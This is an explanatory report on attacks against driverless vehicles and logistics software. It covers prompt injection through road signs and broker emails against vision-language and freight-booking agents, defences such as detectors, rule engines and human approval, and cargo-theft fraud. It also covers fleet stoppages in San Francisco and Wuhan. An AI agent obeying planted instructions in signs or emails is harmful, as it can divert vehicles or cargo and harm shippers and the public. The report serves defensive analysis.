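The experiments used research systems and general-purpose models, not commercial robotaxis or delivery vans. Ling and colleagues write that real-time constraints limit the use of vision-language models in safety-critical control, and that developers mainly use them to describe or analyse scenes. Wang and Liu give the example of the British company Wayve's prototype Lingo-1, which explains driving decisions in words.

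In 2024, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto began supplying customers with a driving system that pairs a vision-language model with a faster driving network. Waymo said in late 2025 that its driving system interprets rare and complicated scenes with a model trained using Google's Gemini. In both designs, another network also processes the scene, so a misleading sign wouldn't be the only evidence. How either system responds to a deliberately deceptive sign is harder to establish because, as Liao and colleagues note, most end-to-end driving systems built on such models are commercial and closed.

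Many other vehicles have no language model that planted text could steer. A warehouse robot that follows VDA 5050 orders receives its route in a fixed format, and dispatch software that minimises total cost works with numbers. The "end-to-end" models that Neolix is developing for its vans may or may not include a language model.

Freight offices can already buy agents that read free text. The software company Numeo offers one that reads and answers emails from freight brokers, the firms that match loads with trucks.

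### What the defences stop

One defense is to separate commands from data. Numeo's *Prompt-injection protection* states that its agent treats a broker's email only as content and takes instructions only from the customer. The vendor gives no test results to support this claim. If the agent relies only on markers in the model's input to separate the two, the model may still follow instructions in a well-written email.

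A stricter design would use a model with no tools to read the email and copy the pickup time, address and price into a form, which conventional software would then act on. This can stop planted commands, because the form has no field for them, but the software could still act on false details, such as a fake address.

Detectors look for malicious instructions before the agent acts on them. *Robust Context-Aware Detection of Malicious Instructions in Text* (2026) tests one on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office tasks. At one setting, no fixed attack succeeded against the banking, workplace-chat or travel agents. Attacks adapted to the detector succeeded 3% to 6% of the time. That is a low rate for a single email, but emails are cheap. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$ and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in $n$ attempts is

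$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each email has a 3% chance of success, an attacker who sends 50 has a 78% chance of succeeding at least once. An operator can reduce that chance by blocking a sender after the first detected attempt, though the attacker can switch to another address.

Chang and colleagues check the text against the user's intent. One call to the model lists all the text and symbols in the picture, a second judges whether they are a legitimate constraint or an attempt to divert the task, and a third makes the plan. They tested this on GPT-4o with seven styles of planted text in image editing. Misleading text succeeded at most 5.3% of the time, and the agent still followed at least 81% of helpful notices. A simple filter stopped all the misleading text but also removed every helpful notice. The method's performance depends on the model, and with DeepSeek-VL, a small open model, the agent followed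 only 38% of helpful notices.

In the driving case, this check stopped the car at the "Road Closed" sign. It would probably also stop the car at a convincing counterfeit, because both signs have the same words and apparent purpose. The vehicle needs evidence from elsewhere to tell them apart, such as the road authority's list of closures, but an attacker may be able to falsify traffic data too. Three model calls also take longer than one, which is usually acceptable for a dispatcher but may not be for a moving car.

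Conventional rule-based software can check the speeds and waypoints in a language model's plan against safe limits. The software doesn't interpret text, so the wording on a sign can't override these checks. *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* (2026), an analysis of threats to robots controlled by language models, warns against designs that pass on the model's plan without such checks. In the robot-car experiment, an independent brake that acted on measured distance could have stopped the car before the obstacle, even after GPT-4o had ordered it forward.

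A rule that caps each purchase order at 10,000 units would block every outcome that the restocking test counts as harm, whichever model ran the agent. The rule engine in *MANGO Arena* blocks and logs each attempted violation. In a real company, staff could use the log to spot an agent that keeps trying forbidden actions. Rules can't catch a harmful action that falls within the limits, such as sending a load to the wrong one of two approved warehouses. They also need to limit retries, because *From Prompt to Physical Actuation* describes attacks that trap an agent in endless replanning.

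Requiring human approval above a value limit covers some of the remaining cases, but there is little measured evidence of how much it helps. The limit has to apply to the value of the cargo, not just to payments. Suppose hauling a trailer of phones worth $1 million costs $2,000. An agent that needs approval only for payments above $10,000 can hand over the phones without asking anyone. The limit should also apply to the daily total, or an attacker can split one large theft into several small ones.

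Approval works only if the approver sees more than the agent's account. *Whispers of Wealth* (2026), a study of attacks on Google's protocol for payments by agents, points out that cryptographic signatures protect a transaction once the agent has decided on it, but not the reasoning behind the decision. Likewise, a person who sees only the agent's summary can approve the false address that misled the agent. The approval screen should show the customer's original order next to the proposed change. Staff should also confirm a new address using a phone number already on file, which helps against human impostors too.

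## How do thieves already divert freight?

Thieves already steal truckloads of freight by impersonating the companies that book and move it. They mostly deceive people rather than software. With one stolen password, a thief can get a warehouse to load the goods and an honest driver to haul them away. These thefts happen hundreds of times a year in the United States and Canada, so they are far better documented than attacks on driverless trucks.

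### What a broker knows about a carrier

A shipper, such as a drinks company, often hires a freight broker to find a trucking company, or carrier. The broker advertises the load on an online marketplace called a load board, and carriers reply. The broker looks up a carrier's insurance and its registration with the Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration, the American truck safety regulator. The broker then agrees a price with the carrier and emails it the pickup details.

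Warehouse staff load the truck and give the driver a bill of lading, a document that lists the goods and their destination. Until delivery, the broker may follow the truck through a tracking device or an app on the driver's phone. The two companies may never meet, so the broker relies on indirect evidence:

| Evidence | What it proves | How a thief gets round it |
|---|---|---|
| Email from the carrier's address | Someone can use that account | Steals the password |
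| Registration number | A carrier with that number exists | Copies the number, or buys the company |
| Load-board login | Someone has the login details | Steals them with a fake login page |
| Tracker position | A device or app reported that position | Falsifies the report |

### Ways to divert a load

Thieves pose as a carrier, book a load under a real or invented company name, and send a truck to collect it. The industry calls this a fictitious pickup. Short and Murray (2025), in *The Fight Against Cargo Theft*, surveyed American trucking companies and found that 4.7% knew of thieves using the company's registration number to steal cargo.

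Some criminals divert freight by buying a genuine carrier. Verisk's *Incident Volume Falls as Organized Crime Reshapes Cargo Theft Landscape* (2026) reports that these sales take place through social media and specialised brokers, with little regulation. The carrier's registration is real and its safety record may be good, so a routine check finds nothing wrong.

In double-brokering, a company that has accepted a load passes it to another company without the shipper's permission. A thief can pose as a carrier to win the load, then pose as a broker and hire a real carrier to take it to a different address. The driver has a valid licence and believes the job is genuine.

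A thief can also wait until a properly vetted carrier has the goods and then send the carrier a new delivery address. This single false order changes the truck's route even though its navigation works correctly. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses Surge to Estimated $725 Million in 2025* (2026) predicted more of these diversions because the industry's controls concentrate on the moment when a broker awards the load.

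Stolen accounts make all of these frauds easier. The FBI's *Cyber-Enabled Strategic Cargo Theft Surging* (2026) describes how criminals use hijacked accounts to advertise fake loads, sometimes tens of thousands. Carriers that reply receive a link that gives the criminals control of their computers. The criminals then bid on real loads in the carrier's name. They also change the carrier's contact details in the federal register and update its insurance records, so that it appears able to carry goods it never accepted before. Drivers who may know only part of the plan collect the loads, and accomplices move the goods to other trucks. Sometimes the criminals then demand a ransom from the broker for the location of the cargo.

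A false tracker position hides the theft while it is under way. If the office sees the truck moving along the expected road, nobody calls the police until it fails to arrive.

### Intruders in trucking companies' computers

The email security company Proofpoint described this kind of intrusion in a November 2025 report, *Remote access, real cargo*. Proofpoint counted nearly two dozen email campaigns against trucking and logistics firms in about two months, ranging from fewer than ten messages to more than 1,000. The intruders sent some messages to carriers that had answered fake load advertisements and inserted others into existing email conversations, where a link from a known contact looked normal.

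The links installed the kind of remote-support software that IT departments use. Antivirus programs may not block it, because it is legitimate and often has a valid signature.

Proofpoint has high confidence that the intruders work with organised crime groups to steal cargo. It has stronger evidence for the intrusions than for the thefts, because it observes malicious emails and software rather than the cargo itself. The most useful evidence connecting the two is a public post by someone at a victim company. According to the post, the intruder deleted the company's bookings, blocked notifications to its dispatcher, added a device to the dispatcher's phone extension, and booked loads in the company's name. The post included a malicious link resembling one that Proofpoint had tracked in July.

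In February 2026, Proofpoint researchers ran a similar group's malicious program inside a decoy network. Help Net Security's *Cargo theft malware actor spent a month inside a decoy network* reports that the intruder had access for more than 30 days. The experiment shows how an intruder behaves after breaking in, but not how often a break-in leads to a stolen load.

### Two truckloads of tequila

In November 2024, two trucks carrying 24,240 bottles of Santo Tequila, worth about $1 million, disappeared after leaving Laredo, Texas. CBS News' *Two truckloads of Guy Fieri's tequila vanished last year* later reported that the drivers were not involved and that there was no hijacking, although the musician Sammy Hagar, a co-founder of the brand, had said there was.

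The logistics company had hired carriers that did not exist, according to Heavy Duty Trucking. WCSX's *Sammy Hagar Surprised As Laredo PD debunks $1M Tequila ‘Hijack’* reports that early in the investigation, Laredo police believed the trucks had gone to California because of a supposed problem at the original warehouse. The case therefore seems to combine impostor carriers, double-brokering and a changed address. Investigators recovered about 11,000 bottles.

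According to an incident report quoted in CDLLife's *$1 million in tequila goes missing in double truck heist in Texas*, the victims believed that the criminals had used a "GPS emulator application" to make the tracking data look normal. Transport Topics' *Guy Fieri’s Tequila Stolen in Double Brokering Scheme* reports that investigators also said the GPS data was falsified.

An emulator makes a phone report a position that the user has chosen. Unlike satellite spoofing, it needs no radio transmitter. The false position never passes through the satellite receiver, so Galileo's signed signals would not have exposed it. A separate tracker among the bottles could have exposed the deception if the thieves had not found the tracker.

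### How much freight do thieves steal this way?

The most detailed running count comes from CargoNet, a network owned by the data company Verisk that collects reports from companies and police in the United States and Canada. It recorded 3,594 incidents in 2025, of which 2,646 were confirmed thefts. Estimated losses that year were nearly $725 million, 60% more than in 2024. In the first nine months of 2026, incidents fell 25% to 2,072, but estimated losses rose 39% to $718.9 million, according to Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026).

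The loss figures are less solid than the counts. The 2025 total equals the average value of a theft multiplied by the number of confirmed thefts:

$$\$273{,}990 \times 2{,}646 \approx \$725\text{ million}$$

If CargoNet calculates that average from thefts with a known value and applies it to the rest, a few very large losses could inflate the total estimate. Verisk's *Cargo Theft Losses More Than Double to $304 Million in Q2* (2026) reports that a small number of multimillion-dollar thefts heavily influenced that quarter's average.

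The counts also depend on who reports. CargoNet found 33% fewer incidents in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, while a different count in Insurance Journal's *Despite Slight Drop in Q3, Cargo Theft Triples at Truck Stops* (2026) shows an 8% drop. Some companies don't report thefts because a claim could raise their insurance premiums.

Short and Murray of the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), an industry research body, surveyed companies instead. They received usable answers from 95 trucking companies, with nearly 90,000 trucks in total, and from 28 brokers and other logistics firms. ATRI publicised the survey through its contacts, LinkedIn and industry meetings, so firms with a theft to report may have been more likely to answer.

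ATRI (2025) estimates that cargo theft costs the industry up to $6.6 billion a year. FreightWaves' *Fear of high premiums keeps cargo theft underreported* gives ATRI's range for cargo stolen from trucking companies as $456.7 million to $937.4 million. CCJ's *Cargo theft costs trucking $18 million per day, most loads never recovered* gives ATRI's estimate of indirect costs, such as lost working time, as three to six times the value of the cargo. Adding the cargo's value to the indirect costs gives about $6.6 billion (seven times $937.4 million) at the top of both ranges, but only $1.8 billion at the bottom.

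None of these sources measures the share of thefts that involve a computer intrusion. The nearest figures are for theft by deception:

| Source | Period | What it counts | Share of thefts or incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| CargoNet data in Short and Murray | 2018 | Theft by fraud | 2.2% |
| CargoNet data in Short and Murray | 2022 | Theft by fraud | 8.9% |
| CargoNet data in Short and Murray | 2023 | Theft by fraud | 25% |
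| Verisk | Second quarter of 2026 | Fictitious pickups | 23% |
| Claims Journal | Third quarter of 2026 | Fictitious pickups | About 25% |
| Short and Murray's survey of trucking companies | 2023 or earlier | Theft by fraud | 20% |
| Short and Murray's survey of logistics firms | 2023 or earlier | Theft by fraud | 63% |

A quarter is a reasonable estimate for theft by deception, but it could be too high for cyber-enabled theft, because a thief can make a fictitious pickup with forged papers and no hacking. It could also be too low, because CargoNet may put some cyber-enabled thefts in another category, such as those in which a thief changes an address from a stolen email account.

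News reports and official warnings often fail to separate cyber-enabled theft from other cargo theft. The FBI's warning about cyber-enabled theft cites losses of nearly $725 million, but that is CargoNet's total for all cargo theft, including trailers stolen from car parks. The Record's *Cargo thieving hackers running sophisticated campaigns* repeats a claim that losses reached $6.6 billion in 2025, driven largely by digital attacks. ATRI published a figure of that size, but it is based on data for 2023, when the trucking companies it surveyed suffered more from pilferage (the theft of part of a load) than from fraud.

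### When software books the load

Freight offices can already automate some email with agents such as Numeo's, and brokers use anti-fraud tools to vet carriers. Verisk, which sells fraud analytics, says these tools work and that criminals now steal or buy genuine identities to get past them. Its account is informed, but it is not based on a controlled comparison. CargoNet's published figures do not separate loads booked by agents from loads booked by people, so claims about how agents affect fraud are still forecasts.

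Human suspicion protects freight less than it might seem to. "There's a huge sense of urgency to get loads," the Proofpoint researcher Ole Villadsen says in National Technology News' *Cargo theft surge linked to cyberattacks as Proofpoint flags organised crime ties*, and dispatchers will abandon caution to win one. If busy staff skipped the identity check on one load in 20, a thief who tried 40 times would have an 87% chance of meeting at least one skipped check. An agent that never skipped the check would close that gap.

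Software can also apply rules that a tired dispatcher might forget. Short and Murray reproduce advice from Matt Minton of the broker C.H. Robinson, who warns carriers about offers far above the market rate, such as $700 for a 30-mile trip. An agent could compare every offer with recent prices in the same area.

But an agent repeats its mistakes just as consistently. If it relies on the phone number in the federal register, a thief who has changed that number passes all 40 times. The agent may also book loads faster than anyone can notice the fraud. The FBI says a carrier may learn of an intrusion only when brokers call about missing loads. By then, an agent working overnight could have given the impostor dozens more loads. Limiting how many loads a carrier can take before it delivers the first would contain this, though it would also slow honest new carriers.

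Agents are also vulnerable to prompt injection, and driverless trucks have no driver who might question a new address. The drivers in the tequila theft did not prevent it, so losing this safeguard may matter less than it seems.

### Checks that interrupt the fraud

A broker can call the carrier back before handing over a load. Minton advises using the number on the company's website or one with a history of use, never the one in a suspicious message. A number from a recently changed entry in the federal register is no safer. Even a call to the right number can fail. In the case described in the public post, the intruder had joined the dispatcher's phone extension. For a valuable load, the broker could also call a second person on a mobile number that the carrier supplied months earlier.

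Checks at pickup matter because, in Short and Murray's survey, 50.5% of thefts from brokers and logistics firms happened at their customers' pickup locations. The FBI recommends photographing the driver, licence, vehicle and number plates, and recording the carrier's registration numbers. Staff also need to check that the truck belongs to the carrier the broker hired, since an honest driver hauling a double-brokered load has a valid licence too. Matching the number plate is little help if the expected number came from a hijacked email account.

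An independent tracker, hidden in the cargo and reporting directly to the shipper, makes an emulator on the driver's phone much less useful. The shipper can set an alarm to go off if the two positions differ or the cargo leaves its planned route. At 60 miles an hour, a truck is 5 miles off course after five minutes, but it could be a thousand miles away if nobody notices until a missed delivery the next day. But the tracker doesn't stop the truck, and thieves can jam it, or discard it when they move the goods to another vehicle.

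A release code is a one-time number that the driver must give before the warehouse hands over the goods. It stops an impostor who knows the load's details but not the code. If the broker emails the code to a hijacked account, the thief gets it too. Minton describes criminals who phone victims and talk them into revealing login codes, and the same trick could work for release codes. The broker can reduce the risk by sending the code to a phone registered earlier and making it valid for only one truck.

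Checks at the warehouse gate don't protect a load if someone changes its destination after the truck leaves. The carrier should treat a new destination as a new order, confirm it with the shipper on a phone number it already has, and keep to the original route until the shipper agrees. A driverless truck could enforce the same rule by refusing any new destination that lacks the shipper's digital signature.

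## How can one fault stop a whole fleet or supply chain?

A fault in something every vehicle shares can stop many of them within minutes, whether it starts with an attacker, a power cut or a programming mistake, while a thief who diverts one truck leaves the rest of the fleet running. Robotaxi fleets stopped in traffic in San Francisco in December 2025 and in Wuhan in March 2026. Neither stoppage was reported as an attack, but both are evidence of what an attack might do, because a car that loses its link or can't get an answer can't determine the cause.

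### How small faults grow

Suppose each of 100 robotaxis has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking down on a given evening. If the breakdowns are independent, the chance that all 100 fail that evening is 1 in $10^{300}$. But if all 100 also depend on one server that fails one evening in 1,000, the whole fleet stops about once every three years, and buying more cars doesn't reduce that risk.

Identical software can also stop a fleet, even when every server is working. Robotaxis running the same program will tend to respond to a dead traffic light in the same way, whereas human drivers would vary. If the program makes each car stop and request help, a hundred cars that reach dead lights will all send their requests at about the same time.

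Either fault can cause a cascading failure, in which one failed part overloads or disables others, which then spread the failure further. A surge of requests can overload the remote-assistance desk, so cars wait minutes for help instead of seconds. These block the lanes behind them, which delays other robotaxis and the crews coming to retrieve the stopped cars. Failures spread more slowly through supply chains, as low stocks run out. A factory with working equipment but only two days of parts stops on the third day of its supplier's outage.

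### San Francisco, 20 December 2025

A fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also requests confirmation from a remote assistant and waits for the reply before going.

For the first few hours this worked. Waymo (2026) reported in a filing to California's transport regulator that the first signals went dark at about noon and confirmation requests surged at about 5 p.m. Answers then took longer than usual, and some cars stood waiting at dark junctions. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its ride service and sped up its efforts to park the cars or return them to their depots.

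Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, a blog post from the days after the blackout, says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day and that the company had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution early in its deployment. The checks were sensible for a single car and had worked in smaller outages, but they failed when hundreds of cars needed them on the same evening.

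Waymo could have acted sooner. Its managers told a city hearing in March that they had not cancelled trips immediately because they wanted riders to reach their destinations, and that the power company's estimates for restoring electricity had been too optimistic, according to The Voice of San Francisco. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Nearly an hour passed between the surge and the suspension, which supports his view.

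Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars spent some time in the blackout area and made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more. In over 96% of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total includes stops in ordinary congestion, so it overstates the effect of the dark signals. The total also doesn't show how long the longest stops lasted, and Waymo declined to disclose this at the hearing. SFCTA (2026), the county transport authority, reports that staff or emergency crews had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times.

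The city's records show the harm more clearly, though they are incomplete because emergency staff had more urgent work than logging robotaxi incidents. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. Most reports came between 6 and 8 p.m., after the suspension of the ride service, which prevented new trips but didn't free the cars that were already stuck.

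One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. Another blocked a street that firefighters needed to reach an active fire. A third obstructed crews arriving at the burning substation at about 2:20 p.m., more than two hours before the surge in requests, so the backlog can't explain every case.

Waymo's hotline for emergency services was also overloaded. City dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline had failed before, on an afternoon in June 2025, when five calls produced no effective response until the mayor sent a text message. In December, the mayor again contacted the company directly.

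Experts quoted in an early report, Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), suspected that the blackout had cut the mobile network, and with it the cars' contact with their assistants. Waymo's later filing describes a backlog and mentions no loss of contact. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, the law scholar Bryant Smith added two more possibilities and labelled them as speculation. The cars may have rejected the assistants' advice, or the assistance desk may have sorted and assigned its requests badly, which can cause longer delays than a staff shortage alone.

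Smith also noticed in the pictures that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam means freeing the cars in the right order, which is difficult if the desk handles each car as a separate case.

### Why the queue grows so suddenly

An invented example shows how a desk can go from comfortable to overwhelmed with little warning. Fifty helpers look after 800 cars, and each helper resolves one request a minute. Let $T$ be the number of minutes a car drives between requests. As long as the desk keeps up, a car drives for $T$ minutes and then stops for one, so the number of cars stopped at any time is about

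$$\frac{800}{T+1}$$

At one request per car every 40 minutes of driving, that is about 20 cars.

The desk can't resolve more than 50 requests a minute. Once it reaches that limit, the number of moving cars falls until they produce only 50 new requests a minute. That happens when $50T$ cars are moving, which leaves

$$800-50T$$

stopped. At one request every 8 minutes, 400 cars are moving and 400 are stopped. The desk frees 50 a minute, so each car waits 8 minutes.

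| Minutes of driving between requests | Cars stopped at any time | Length of each stop |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20 | 1 minute |
| 20 | 38 | 1 minute |
| 15 | 50 | 1 minute |
| 12 | 200 | 4 minutes |
| 8 | 400 | 8 minutes |
| 4 | 600 | 12 minutes |

The number of stopped cars rises by only 30 as the interval shrinks from 40 minutes to 15, then quadruples between 15 minutes and 12. A supervisor who watches waiting times would see nothing unusual until the desk was almost at capacity. In practice the sharp rise would start somewhat earlier, because requests arrive in bursts. Stopped cars would also lead to more stopped cars, since a stopped robotaxi is an unusual obstacle that may prompt the next one to request help. If that cut the interval from 8 minutes to 4, another 200 cars would stop.

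Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports about 70 assistants on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars in February 2026, or 43 cars per assistant, compared with the 16 above. If all the cars were driving and each request took a minute, all the assistants would be busy if each car asked for help about every 42 minutes. Whether the cars normally come near that rate is unknown. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that seven driverless-vehicle companies answered a US senator's questions about remote assistance, but none disclosed how often its assistants intervene.

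An attacker could fill such a queue without breaking into the operator's computers. Any event that causes uncertainty in many cars' software at the same moment would be enough, and a blackout has already had this effect accidentally.

### Wuhan, 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan, in central China, began receiving calls at 8:57 p.m. about driverless cars from Baidu's Apollo Go robotaxi service blocking the roads, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). In a video cited in Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026), a traffic officer said at least 100 cars had stopped. Some were in fast lanes or in the middle of elevated roads. TechNode reports several rear-end collisions but no injuries.

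*Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale* (Wang, 2026) describes a passenger whose 20-minute trip took nearly two hours because the car stopped on an elevated part of the Third Ring Road. The doors would open, but the passenger stayed inside because of the fast traffic. Customer service did not answer repeated calls, while the app still showed the trip as under way.

At a briefing the next morning, the police attributed the stoppage to a suspected "system failure" and said that the investigation was continuing. They did not mention a lost connection.

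About half an hour after the passenger's car stopped, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". Customer service gave another rider the same reason, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University, thought a lost connection between the cars and the back end was more likely than a fault in the driving software, because so many cars had stopped together. By July, *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, stated as fact, without naming a source, that 80 to 100 cars had lost contact with the cloud platform and stopped where they were, as their minimal-risk strategy required.

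The lost-connection account is plausible and fits one detail in Wang's report. The passenger's car moved off the main carriageway after the in-car emergency system finally responded, so the car could still drive. But bad data from a working server might also stop many cars and leave them able to move later. The Wuhan fleet has over 1,000 cars, according to an AI-generated summary on Caixin's page. If that is right, the fault may have reached only some of them, such as those using one server or one part of the mobile network.

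Baidu has disclosed almost nothing about what happened in March. It did not immediately answer Reuters, and FintecDaily reported on 5 September that the company had still not published the cause or the fixes. When it announced its first-quarter results in May, Baidu (2026) said the service had "an outstanding safety record". A notice to riders, updated on 18 August, lists network failure, loss of communication, hacking and power failure among the risks they accept, but such a broad list is weak evidence about the March incident.

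Apollo Go stopped taking orders across Wuhan on 1 April, and regulators reportedly froze new permits nationwide (The Standard, *China suspends new autonomous vehicle permits after Baidu outage Bloomberg News reports*). In June, *趴窝60天后，武汉人呼唤萝卜快跑* (王, 2026) described rows of the cars under covers in a Wuhan car park, although the service had resumed in Shenzhen, Chongqing and other cities. On 3 August, *消息称百度萝卜快跑在武汉市恢复运营* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reported that people could call a car again in three Wuhan districts. Riders completed trips in one district, but in another the app accepted orders and no car came.

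Later news makes even that partial return uncertain. 虎嗅's *武汉Robotaxi模式能否走向全国* (27 November 2026) quotes a local authority as saying that Apollo Go was testing on roads in one development zone to prepare for a phased return of commercial service. The August rides may have been a limited trial, or the service may have shrunk again. Wuhan's transport bureau promised in April to publish the results of its investigation, but the 虎嗅 article, published nearly eight months after the stoppage, gives no cause for it.

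If the press account is correct, the two stoppages had nearly opposite causes. In San Francisco the cars could reach the desk but the desk couldn't keep up, while in Wuhan the cars couldn't reach the back end at all. An attacker might therefore be able to cause a similar stoppage just by overloading the cloud service or cutting it off, if the cars stop in the lane when they get no reply. The attacker wouldn't need to take over the service and send false commands, as intruders on carmakers' servers could.

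### How many stopped cars would close a city?

In *Cyberphysical risks of hacked internet-connected vehicles* (2019), the physicists Vivek, Yanni and colleagues modeled an attack that stops a random share of all the cars in Manhattan at the same moment and leaves them where they are. In the model, a street closes when stopped cars block all its lanes. They used percolation theory, the mathematics of how networks break into separate pieces, to find the point at which nobody could drive across the city.

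At rush hour, the streets split into isolated groups of blocks when about 20% of all cars had stopped. Drivers could still creep around within their own group but couldn't leave it. With about 10% stopped, traffic still moved, but too slowly for emergency vehicles. Only some of the cars need to be vulnerable. If 40% had an internet connection, an attacker would have to stop half of those to reach 20%.

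A simplified calculation shows why there is a threshold. Take a block with two lanes and room for 15 pairs of cars side by side. If each car has stopped with probability $p$, the chance that at least one pair blocks both lanes is

$$1-(1-p^2)^{15}$$

Doubling the share of stopped cars from 10% to 20% more than triples the share of closed blocks, from 14% to 46%. On a very large square grid, long trips become impossible once half the blocks close at random, and 46% is close to that threshold.

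The model leaves out traffic that spills from blocked streets into open ones, so the researchers expected that fewer stopped cars would be enough in reality. They also thought that cities without Manhattan's regular grid might fare worse. But the model doesn't allow time for people to push cars aside. It also doesn't estimate how likely such an attack is, and stopping a fifth of all traffic would probably require breaking into several carmakers' systems at once.

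No robotaxi fleet is close to that share of a city's traffic. The 829 Waymo cars in the San Francisco blackout would have made up 20% only if about 4,100 cars had been on the road. But the threshold is a poor guide to the harm from a smaller stoppage, because robotaxis don't stop at random places. In San Francisco, many stopped at junctions, where one car can block two streets, and a single car held up the ambulance.

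### Three supply chains that stopped

Attackers have not yet carried out a large attack on a driverless fleet, but they have stopped companies that move goods. In three well-documented cases, the trucks, ships and machines still worked, but the companies had lost the computers they used to direct them.

In June 2017, the NotPetya malware disrupted the Danish shipping company Maersk, which was not its intended target. Attackers had hidden the malware in an update to M.E.Doc, an accounting program that many firms in Ukraine use for their taxes, and Maersk had the program on a computer in Odesa. From there the malware spread by itself, using a flaw in Windows and passwords taken from the memory of infected machines. *The Untold Story of NotPetya* (Andy Greenberg, Wired, 2018) describes how it disrupted 17 of Maersk's 76 port terminals but left the ships' own computers unaffected. Trucks queued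 at the gates because the terminals had lost the records of what each container held and where it was going.

Maersk had many copies of the system that controlled staff logins, and each kept the others up to date. The malware wiped all of them except one in Ghana, which a power cut had disconnected. The copies protected the company against the failure of any one machine but not against an attack that reached all of them.

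United Natural Foods (UNFI), a large American grocery distributor and the main supplier of the Whole Foods chain, found intruders in its network on 5 June 2025. It took systems offline to contain them, which disrupted orders and deliveries, and some shops had gaps on their shelves within days. At the start of September 2025, the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover also shut down its systems, and its factories stopped. In both cases, much of the stoppage came from the company's own precautions. An operator that suspected an intruder in its fleet's cloud service would face the same choice between shutting the service down and leaving it exposed.

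| Company | How the attack spread | Duration | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maersk | A poisoned software update, then automatically through the company's network | About ten days to rebuild 4,000 servers and 45,000 computers | $250 million to $300 million for Maersk |
| Jaguar Land Rover | Not publicly established | More than five weeks before a phased restart of production | About £1.9 billion across the British economy |
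| UNFI | Not publicly established | About three weeks until core ordering and invoicing systems returned | $350 million to $400 million in lost sales |

The cost figures cover different losses, so they are not a ranking of the attacks. Maersk and UNFI estimated their own losses. The figure for Jaguar Land Rover also includes losses to suppliers and dealers. It comes from the Cyber Monitoring Centre, a British body that models the cost of large cyber incidents. The centre estimated that the attack affected more than 5,000 organisations.

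Stock determines how quickly such a stoppage reaches other firms. If a supplier is out of action for $D$ days and its customer holds $s$ days of stock, the customer stands idle for

$$\max(0,\;D-s)$$

days. A shop with six days of tinned food doesn't notice a five-day outage, but with two days of fresh milk it has empty shelves for three. Carmakers hold few parts, to save money. The damage at Jaguar Land Rover also ran the other way, to suppliers that had parts to sell and no factory to take them. Some were small firms without enough cash to wait five weeks, and the British government guaranteed a £1.5 billion loan to support the supply chain.

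### From ports and factories to driverless fleets

The three cases are good evidence that an attacker can stop vehicles without hacking any of them. If a dispatcher loses its list of jobs, working vans have no destinations, just as Maersk's containers had none. The cases also suggest that recovery takes much longer than the attack. NotPetya did most of its damage at Maersk within hours, but rebuilding took over a week.

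These incidents are a weaker guide to the size of the loss, because all three companies could fall back on people. Maersk's staff took bookings by phone and private messaging accounts, and its chairman said that volumes fell by only about 20% during the rebuilding. UNFI, which has annual sales of about $31 billion, filled some orders by hand and lost the equivalent of four or five days' sales in an outage of about three weeks. A driver can still deliver groceries from a paper list, but a driverless van can't, and many of the smaller models have no seat for a driver.

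The operator of a robotaxi fleet also has minutes to respond instead of days. A ship can wait at anchor and an idle factory does not endanger passers-by, but a robotaxi stopped in a traffic lane is a hazard within seconds, as the rear-end collisions in Wuhan showed. For now, the economic damage would probably be smaller than in the three cases, because driverless vans carry few parcels, even in China.

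Restarting the fleet could also be harder than rebuilding an office network. Maersk's technicians could reinstall computers side by side on desks, but vans would be scattered across a city with parcels locked inside. If the intruder had also reached the update service, the operator couldn't trust a remote repair and might have to send someone to each vehicle. At half an hour per van, 200 technicians would need 25 hours to repair 10,000 vans, not counting travel through the traffic the vans were blocking.

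## What limits the damage, and what do the rules require?

Stopping is usually safe for one driverless car but harmful when hundreds do it at once, and an attacker may be able to trigger a mass stoppage without controlling any of the cars. Operators can limit the damage by giving vehicles a better fallback than stopping and by preventing any single fault from reaching the whole fleet. Most existing rules cover the behavior of a single vehicle.

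### What a cut-off vehicle can do

A vehicle that loses its cloud link has four main options.

| Response | What the vehicle needs | What happens when hundreds do it |
|---|---|---|
| Stop in the lane | Working brakes | Roads close at once, and following drivers may hit the stopped cars |
| Pull over | A reliable local position, a clear view of the roadside and a free space | The free spaces run out |
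| Finish the trip on local sensors | A stored map and a route received before the fault | Cars drive on without news of closures, and the operator can't recall them |
| Return to base | The same, plus enough charge and room at the depot | Cars queue in the street outside the depot |

Stopping in the lane makes sense if the brakes, steering or main sensors are failing, because driving on would be more dangerous. Losing the link doesn't damage any of these. If the press account of the Wuhan stoppage is right, the cars stopped in traffic even though they could still drive.

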